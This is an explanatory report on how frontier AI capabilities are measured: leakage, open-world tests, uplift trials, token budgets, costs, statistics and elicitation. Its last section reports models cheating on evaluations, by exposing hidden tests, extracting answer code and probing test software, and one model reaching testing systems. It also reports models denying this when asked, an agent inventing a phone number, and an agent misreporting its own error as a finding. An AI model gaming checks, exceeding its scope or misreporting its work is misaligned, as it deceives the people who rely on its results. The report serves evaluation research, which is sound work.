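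Tasks can also lose their value if they leak. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that test questions from well-known benchmarks often get into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. A model can then do well on the test without having the ability being tested. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private for this reason, and when it tests an open-source model, it has to find a hosting company that will not retain the data.

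Barry recalculated METR's results without the public tasks to check whether those tasks were distorting them. Most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40% because the model had scored highly on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Those scores seem to have been legitimate, so strong scores on a few tasks can change a horizon substantially even without cheating.

Keeping tasks secret does not fully prevent developers from training their models for a test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this could happen with METR's test, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025 the most capable models could handle tasks of one to four hours. METR had only 14 tasks of that length, and their topics were public. Training on many similar problems might raise a model's measured time horizon more than its general ability.

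In cybersecurity, the materials are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI avoided this cost in its test of Astra by using known flaws.

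A tester who buys an unpublished flaw also can't ethically keep it secret for long. Reporting it to the software's maintainers protects users, but once the flaw is no longer secret, future models may learn about it in training. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be realistic, but nobody would know how many flaws there were to find, so a model that found nothing might be weak or might have searched in the wrong place.

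### Open-world evaluations

Real work is much more plentiful than artificial tasks. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which an AI agent takes on a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and people study in detail what it does. Testers run one task or a handful instead of hundreds. They can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

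For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the company's review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review form. The test cost $1,000, of which $25 was spent on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

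A standard coding benchmark would have revealed little of this. The experiment showed that agents might soon be able to flood app stores with submissions, and the researchers told Apple four weeks before they published. Other groups have tried larger projects. In one, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, which turns code into instructions for a computer. It could compile the Linux kernel.

This realism makes results hard to repeat or compare. If two agents each try a task once, their results may differ only by luck. Apple may change its forms, and next year's agent may find an account of this year's attempt online. A person who helps an agent past an obstacle may also contribute more to the result than is reported. Expert reviewers can reduce the risk of unreported help by recording every intervention, but the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (units of text), and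 reviewers may still miss something.

Open-world evaluations are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. One success proves that the task is possible under those conditions, but one failure is compatible with almost any level of ability, since even a model that succeeds 90% of the time will sometimes fail. If a model fails all six attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 straight failures, and few testers could afford 60 attempts at building a compiler. Fixed suites remain the practical way to compare models and follow trends, provided they still contain tasks that the models fail.

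### Trials on office work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to combine realistic work with a fixed way of grading. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The models had to gather context and use tools themselves.

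In the October 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

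In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could have passed this work, but an experienced researcher would reject it.

Epoch tested six models in its next round in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard of being an acceptable substitute for Epoch's staff, although Fable 5.2 and Astra lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

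Epoch's tasks are easier to repeat than the App Store submission by Kapoor's group, but they represent the work of a single organisation. They can also become too easy. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

### Uplift studies

Many threats involve a person working with a model, and a test of the model alone may miss what the two can do together. Uplift studies measure this directly, but they have become harder to run as people have come to depend on AI.

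METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. It began a larger study that August, but many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The study therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so its estimate of the benefit was too low.

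Becker and colleagues describe two other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time they had spent on any one task. METR believes that more recent models do make programmers faster, but no longer considers this kind of trial a reliable way to measure the speedup.

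In METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud got around some of these difficulties by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

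Nobody had to work without AI, participants could not choose which tasks to contribute, and a computer could measure how fast the script ran. But the study compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with a clear numerical goal, the sort of work models do best. If METR reused the task with stronger models, scores could saturate as on any other test, because there is a limit to how fast the script can run.

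Biology tests still need a comparison group without a model, because the concern is that AI will let novices do work they otherwise could not. Luca Righetti, who had criticised tests that leave a model's danger uncertain, helped run a randomised trial in biology and published lessons from it in METR's *Notes* in February 2026. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use a model may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

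Trials of this kind need many participants when the work is difficult. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and a model raises this to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the model raised success from 50% to 75% on an easier procedure, fewer than 60 people per group would be enough. Testing easier steps saves money, but researchers then learn less about the steps that hold attackers back.

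### Whether benchmarks overstate or understate ability

Much of the evidence from real work suggests that benchmarks overstate models' abilities. METR looked at AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A change can fix the fault the benchmark checks for and still be unfit to add to the project.

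*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much larger for long tasks. It compares projections of METR's time horizons, based on Epoch's general index, with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

These ratios probably exaggerate the gap between benchmarks and real work. They use horizons at 80% success, which are about ten times too long for statistical reasons, according to the outside reanalysis. If that correction applies here, the ratios shrink to about three and four. Converting Epoch's index into hours may account for some of the remaining gap. Even so, a threefold gap would matter to anyone using METR's trend to predict when AI will take over research.

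One reader defended the time horizon in a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, conceding that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game but saying that six years of data and similar trends on other benchmarks make exponential progress hard to dispute. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI publication, argues that the other benchmarks share the measure's faults, because many of their figures for how long tasks take people are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and developers train heavily for all of them. If so, their agreement adds less support than it seems to. The objection casts more doubt on the trend's exact level and slope than on the progress itself, since Epoch has also handed some of its own chart-making to AI.

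Benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. An agent may fail because of a usage limit or a badly designed button, and testers who run hundreds of tasks can't give each one a large budget or help the agent past such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues add that a benchmark measures average performance, while people watching for new dangers want to know what a model can do at its best.

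Measuring models at a fixed success rate may understate their ability relative to people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. However, the testers were new to each project, and employees who know their work well would probably be harder to beat.

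How much a model's errors matter depends on the risk being tested. A company that wants to replace its researchers needs a model that does acceptable work nearly every time, so a benchmark that ignores poor judgement will overstate the threat of automated research. An attacker trying to break into a computer may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and the attacker can easily tell which one worked. Repeated attempts help less when a model lacks a necessary skill, which may be true of GPT-5 on the tasks it failed every time. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers report success rates for a given budget or number of attempts alongside a model's best result, which would help distinguish these cases.

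## What it costs to run the tests

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the test's budget. A model that runs out of tokens fails a task it might have finished with more, and a tester who can afford only one run per task cannot tell whether a success came from luck or reliable skill.

### What goes into the bill

The cost of an evaluation is roughly:

*C* = *M* × *N* × *R* × *T* × *p* + *G* + *H*

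The runs cost *M* × *N* × *R* × *T* × *p*, where *M* is the number of models, *N* the number of tasks, *R* the number of runs per task, *T* the average number of tokens per run and *p* the average price of a token. Grading costs *G*, and any hardware that the tasks need beyond the model itself costs *H*. If a tester gives one model 100 tasks and runs each five times, using 10 million tokens per run at $1 per million tokens, the runs cost $5,000.

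*M* is often larger than it looks. Comparing a new model with an old one is fair only under the same conditions, so testers may have to rerun the old model. Each extra scaffold also adds a full set of runs.

Tokens per run are the hardest factor to predict. A coding agent works in rounds, and in each round its software sends the model the whole history so far. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 100 rounds produces a history of 200,000 tokens, but the model reads about 10 million in total. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that input accounts for most of the cost of coding agents, even with the discounts that providers give for repeated text. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Models asked to predict their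 own token use consistently underestimated it.

The cost of a test depends on more than the price per token. In *OpenRUA* (2026), an experiment in which general-purpose models control robots, GPT-6 Astra cost $11.80 per attempt at medium reasoning effort and succeeded 62.5% of the time. At high effort it wrote more in each round, but the average cost per attempt fell to $10.00 and the success rate rose to 69%, which lowered the cost per success from about $19 to $14.50. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the models compared, but not the lowest cost per success.

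Grading can cost more than the runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives figures for PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The agent's work costs about $8,000. Grading the results costs another $1,320 with a small AI model, or about $16,600 with a stronger one. Hardware costs matter most when the task is to train a model, and cheaper tokens don't reduce them. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 data-science competitions, which comes to 1,800 processor hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour.

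The formula also leaves out the work of building the tasks, which can cost far more than running a model on them.

### How the budget changes the score

AISI measured how much test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task, affects evaluation results (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. It ran every task five times in each of two conditions. The model could submit new answers in both conditions, but was told whether each answer was right in only one. When its history grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary.

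The software recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. A single long run therefore also shows whether it would have succeeded at any smaller budget, so the researchers could plot the success rate against the token budget. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest commonly used budget and the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap in the study | Average gain |
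|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

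The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little because some testers already use large budgets on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the research, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the improvement therefore comes at budgets below the largest that existing tests use. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference at any stage.

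The effect of larger token budgets was clearest in cybersecurity. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks took agents more than 10 million tokens to solve, and some of these took up to 50 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

For the strongest models, AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon also rose, from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, which made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. In February, AISI estimated at the smaller budget that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend became 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months.

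The figure of 14 hours is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in the suite took people 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. AISI said in the same post that it kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because, without it, models succeeded too often for their horizons to be measured.

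Lyptus Research found a similar effect on hacking tasks. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder.

### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long 289 hacking and software tasks take people with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. Longer tasks needed more tokens, and the relationship followed a power law:

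tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*b*

AISI's estimates of *b* range from about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens if *b* is 0.7, and ten times as many if *b* is 1.

AISI also gives rounded examples, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. These figures rise much faster than the formula predicts. Under the formula, an hour-long task should need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour week between 13 and 40 times as many as an hour. The examples imply about 1,000 times as many at each step. A tester who budgeted from them could set aside far too much for a long task. The fitted range is the better guide, although individual tasks vary a lot around it and AISI has checked it only in hacking and software.

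Suppose a model needs a million tokens for an hour-long task and *b* is 1. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it can finish tasks of up to two and a half hours, and it will fail every longer one, however capable it is. With a cap of 50 million, it can finish tasks of up to 50 hours. Either cap allows a full attempt at tasks shorter than two and a half hours. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

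When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, the measured horizon rose sevenfold, which suggests that tokens were not the only limit. The models presumably also lacked the skill for some tasks, and the suite had few tasks long enough to show the effect of a larger budget.

### When extra tokens don't help

Several experiments have found much smaller benefits from extra computing. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models stopped improving as their runs got longer. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents had to improve other models through further training. On school maths problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder problems, the agents kept refining their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy peaked in medium-cost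 runs. In the most expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

These results conflict with AISI's less than they appear to. When a model attempts the same problem four times, the longest attempt is often one where it got stuck, so long runs can have poor results even if some would succeed with a higher cap. AISI's method also can't produce a falling curve, because it counts a run as a success from the moment it first reaches a right answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

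Whether AISI's rule is fair depends on the threat. Tests with larger budgets measure the danger from hacking better, because an attacker can usually tell which break-in worked. In biology they could exaggerate the danger, because a novice who asks for help with a laboratory procedure may get one right answer among several wrong ones and be unable to tell which it is.

AISI recommends that testers publish the whole curve. If it is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2026) also describes ability as a curve of score against expenditure, and expects that on most current tasks the curve will flatten sooner for AI agents than for people. In a related proposal for an "expenditure horizon", METR (2026) measures costs in money so that they can include the computing AI researchers use for their experiments, which a count of the model's tokens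 would leave out. The method works less well when progress on a problem comes in sudden jumps.

### Measured prices

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Their system ran hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

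By April 2026, one run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, scaffold and budget. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

The $40,000 paid for one run of each task in each set-up. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000 if the other factors stayed the same. The leaderboard has instead grown unevenly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs of 54 models, but only nine models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations are missing because of the expense.

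Safety tests with large token budgets cost more per run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, hacking runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, paid up to $20 for most of its hard challenges and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 per run, testing a model five times on each of 107 tasks would cost $5,350. In the robot experiment with Astra, each attempt cost $10 to $12 in October 2026, so 200 attempts for one model at one setting come to $2,000 to $2,400.

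A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model can easily afford to run these tests, but Hugging Face points out that running the GAIA benchmark once can cost a university group more than a doctoral student's annual travel budget.

### What repetition buys

If a model succeeds on a share *s* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that share is:

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

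The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error, and halving the margin takes four times as many runs. With a success rate of 50%, 100 runs give a margin of 9.8 percentage points either way, and 400 runs give 4.9.

Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, because some tasks are simply easier for the model than others. GPT-5's results on METR's mid-length tasks, for instance, fell roughly into thirds: always solved, never solved and mixed. Running the first two groups again would teach METR almost nothing. If the model has an even chance on each task in the mixed group, then two-thirds of the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks and one-third from luck. The standard error for *N* tasks with *R* runs each becomes:

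SE = √(0.167/*N* + 0.083/(*N* × *R*))

Extra runs reduce only the second term. The table compares three designs. The middle column applies when testers want to know how the model would do on all tasks of this kind. The right-hand column applies when they care only about the tasks in the suite, for example when comparing two models on them.

| Design | Margin for all tasks of this kind | Margin for the tasks in the suite |
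|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | ±9.8 points | ±5.7 points |
| 100 tasks, eight runs each | ±8.2 points | ±2.0 points |
| 800 tasks, one run each | ±3.5 points | ±2.0 points |

Running a fixed suite eight times is a good way to find out whether one model beats another on it. It is much less useful for measuring a model's general ability. Testers need more tasks for that, and hard tasks are scarce.

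Repeating a test can also show whether a model is dependable. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent succeeded 60% of the time in single runs but solved 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have been expected to solve less than 2% of them all eight times. It was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run could not have shown.

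### Cheaper abilities, more expensive frontier tests

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, while the price of running the best model of the day on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. For software engineering, the data were too sparse to rule out the possibility that the price of reaching a given score had not fallen at all.

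The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because the best models use far more tokens. In one paper's example, the price of computing falls tenfold in a year, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing. The new record therefore costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though matching last year's score now costs a tenth of what it did then.

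Part of the increase comes from harder tests. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that an agent that spends more tokens on a bigger job may be no less efficient, since a person would also need longer. If an agent costs 5% of a human's wage on both a one-hour task and a 40-hour task, the longer run costs 40 times as much, but the agent is just as cost-effective relative to a human.

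By this standard, many tests are still cheap. joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. Each of its machine-learning problems would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars on each. AISI's most expensive hacking run cost less than half of the $150 that METR once paid programmers per hour of work.

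Together, the two trends give safety testers a reason to spend heavily soon after a model appears. Suppose a hacking attack costs $1,000 in tokens per success, too much for most criminals. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, it will cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 the year after that. Cottier makes this argument in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* and suggests that thorough, timely tests of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. A tester who waits for the price to fall will learn about the attack at about the time many other people can afford it.

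### Ways to spend less

Many test questions are redundant, so evaluators can save computing by using fewer of them. One study of HELM, a large collection of language tests, cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another reduced a set of 14,000 exam questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because differences between models tend to show up in a small share of the questions.

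For agents, the largest saving Hugging Face found was a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each task is a long run whose outcome depends partly on chance, so testers can't drop as many tasks without losing the ranking. The method keeps the tasks on which 30% to 70% of earlier attempts succeeded, because these best distinguish between models. That suits a leaderboard but could be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, because it drops the tasks that nearly every model fails. A new model's first success on one of those tasks may be the evaluation's most important result.

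**Stopping early.** Most testers decide in advance how often to run each task. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue that a fixed number of runs wastes money on some questions and is too small to settle others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that uses results as they arrive to calculate the range in which the model's true score probably lies, for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops testing a task or group once the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires a range one-fifth as wide, because results for a model that almost never succeeds could otherwise look settled too soon.

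*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, nearly all with 200 questions and ten runs of each. The tool would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97%, while changing scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. These settings used exam questions and writing exercises, and the tool can save less on long agent tests. An evaluation with 100 tasks and five runs of each has a margin of error of at least 4.4 points when the score is near 50%, so it would never reach Pilditch's target of 2.5 points. The tool could then stop only because the margin was no longer shrinking or because the tester had accepted a wider one. Even a small reduction is worthwhile, though, when each run costs $10 or more.

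**Forecasting from cheap runs.** Success tends to rise steadily with each doubling of the token budget, so testers can try to extend the curve to estimate results for longer runs without paying for them. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens.

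In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens each were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, compared with almost 27 billion for the full test, which had five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. But the researchers found it hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time. Short runs could help testers decide which models to evaluate fully, but they are weak evidence that a model can't do something.

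Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish only a final score. Hugging Face recommends publishing the full records in a common format, Every Eval Ever, so that others can reuse them. Kapoor and Stroebl released all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

By Hugging Face's figures, choosing tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost of testing agents by 50% to 71%, while sharing runs so that each is used twice would halve it. For agents, then, the figures don't support the company's expectation that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests put together. But the two savings can be combined, and sharing doesn't require anyone to drop the hard tasks.

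Safety testers can't publish everything, because a full record of a hacking run may contain a working attack and published tasks can end up in training data. They could still publish the number of tokens and runs and the success rate at each budget without giving away the tasks. AISI is already sharing its work on test-time compute with international partners.

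## Whether a score shows what the model can do

More runs and larger budgets make a score more precise, but the score can still be badly wrong. It will be too low if testers fail to get the model's best performance or if the model holds back on purpose, and too high if the model cheats. Checking for these problems can take longer than running the test.

### Getting a model's best performance

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get from a model and the score it could reach with a better set-up. Testers can try to narrow this gap by changing the prompt, which defines success and what the model may use, or the scaffold, which determines the model's tools and how much of its earlier work it can access. They can also fine-tune the model, for example to stop it refusing or to show it how to approach a type of task. A larger token budget often helps too.

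A developer's safeguards can widen the gap between a model's score and what it can do. If a filter stops a model halfway through a simulated attack, evaluators learn little about its hacking ability. When AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks, it had the developers' filters switched off. It also gave the models internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it.

In 2025 AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments. An experiment of this kind usually goes roughly as follows:

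1. Testers run the model with a plain prompt and scaffold to get a baseline.
2. They divide the tasks into a practice set and a final set.
3. On the practice set, they change one thing at a time. They read the failed runs to find out whether the model lacked a skill or met an obstacle they could remove.
4. They choose the best set-up and run both it and the baseline on the final set.
5. They report both scores, along with the changes that did not help, so that readers can judge how hard they tried.

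The final set matters because the highest score from many attempts is partly due to luck. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task whichever prompt they use. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 63% on average, but on new tasks it will average 50%.

The measured effect of a better set-up varies widely. In February, METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. One of METR's scaffolds is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code and Codex did not produce longer time horizons than METR's default scaffolds, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An outside tester may therefore not need a developer's own tools to get a fair result on software tasks.

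A few sentences in the prompt can greatly change how many tasks a model solves honestly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty hacking exercises from Cybench. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight of them honestly. When instructed to solve them legitimately and not look for the answers, it solved 20.

Academic papers often leave out the information needed to judge such effects. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that tested language models. Reasoning models can work through a problem before answering, but only 21% of the full-text articles on them disclosed whether this feature was on. The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. A claim in an abstract that AI can't do a task may therefore be based on an old model with its best features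 turned off. Small shortfalls can also add up. If nine separate choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, only 63% remains, assuming the choices act independently. In practice they may not, since a good scaffold may make up for a poor prompt.

### One set of runs, several scores

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can distort a result. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to score better. Using its standard scaffold, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task the model exposed hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

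METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

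It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. As with Mythos 5, it relied on the long-term trend and on information from the developer, in this case OpenAI's results on other benchmarks. Cheating could have raised those results too if OpenAI had not checked for it.

In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, each model had one run at each of 23 exercises. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 passed two exercises honestly and eight by cheating, and also cheated in five of its 13 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed eight honestly and 11 by cheating, and cheated in all four of its failed runs.

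| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Count cheated passes as successes | 10 of 23 (43%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Count them as failures | 2 of 23 (9%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Drop every run with cheating | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| New runs with an instruction not to cheat, counting honest passes | 9 of 23 (39%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |

Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as if it could not have done the work. This was clearly wrong for Opus 4.8, which solved most of the exercises honestly when told to. Dropping the runs where the model cheated assumes that it cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. Opus 4.8 cheated in every run where it did not solve the exercise honestly, so dropping those runs removed all its failures.

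For both models, counting cheated passes as successes came closest to the results of the new runs. But this would be a poor general rule. The models could often solve these medium exercises without cheating, while a model may cheat on a very long task because it can't do it any other way. Rerunning the task with clearer rules is better.

Telling models not to cheat doesn't always work. Across all the models, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33% to 19% with a plain instruction, and to 8.5% with a stern one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. But the plain instruction seems to have made Gemini 3 Flash cheat more, in 70% of its runs instead of 30%. Even with the stern instruction, eight models passed some exercises by cheating. They also searched less for published solutions and probed the test's own software more, which closing off the internet would not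 prevent.

The right rule also depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker doesn't care whether a model follows the rules of an exercise, and a model that breaks into the testing software has shown some real hacking skill, though not the skill the exercise was meant to measure. Downloading a published answer shows very little, since a real target has no published answer.

### How often models cheat

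Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Kouremetis and colleagues report that CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of its Cybench records, while they found it in a third of their own runs with the ordinary prompt. They counted failed attempts and more kinds of behaviour than CAISI did. They also gave the models web search without telling them not to look for solutions, so many people would consider some of what they call cheating a sensible use of the tools.

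Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) tried to cheat in the hacking tests. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. By this standard, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, compared with 57% in the Cybench experiment with the ordinary prompt. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed some cases.

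More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less in AISI's tests, which suggests that how a developer trains a model strongly affects how much it cheats. In one misconfigured task that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably admit it, and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for the results it publishes, which slows its work.

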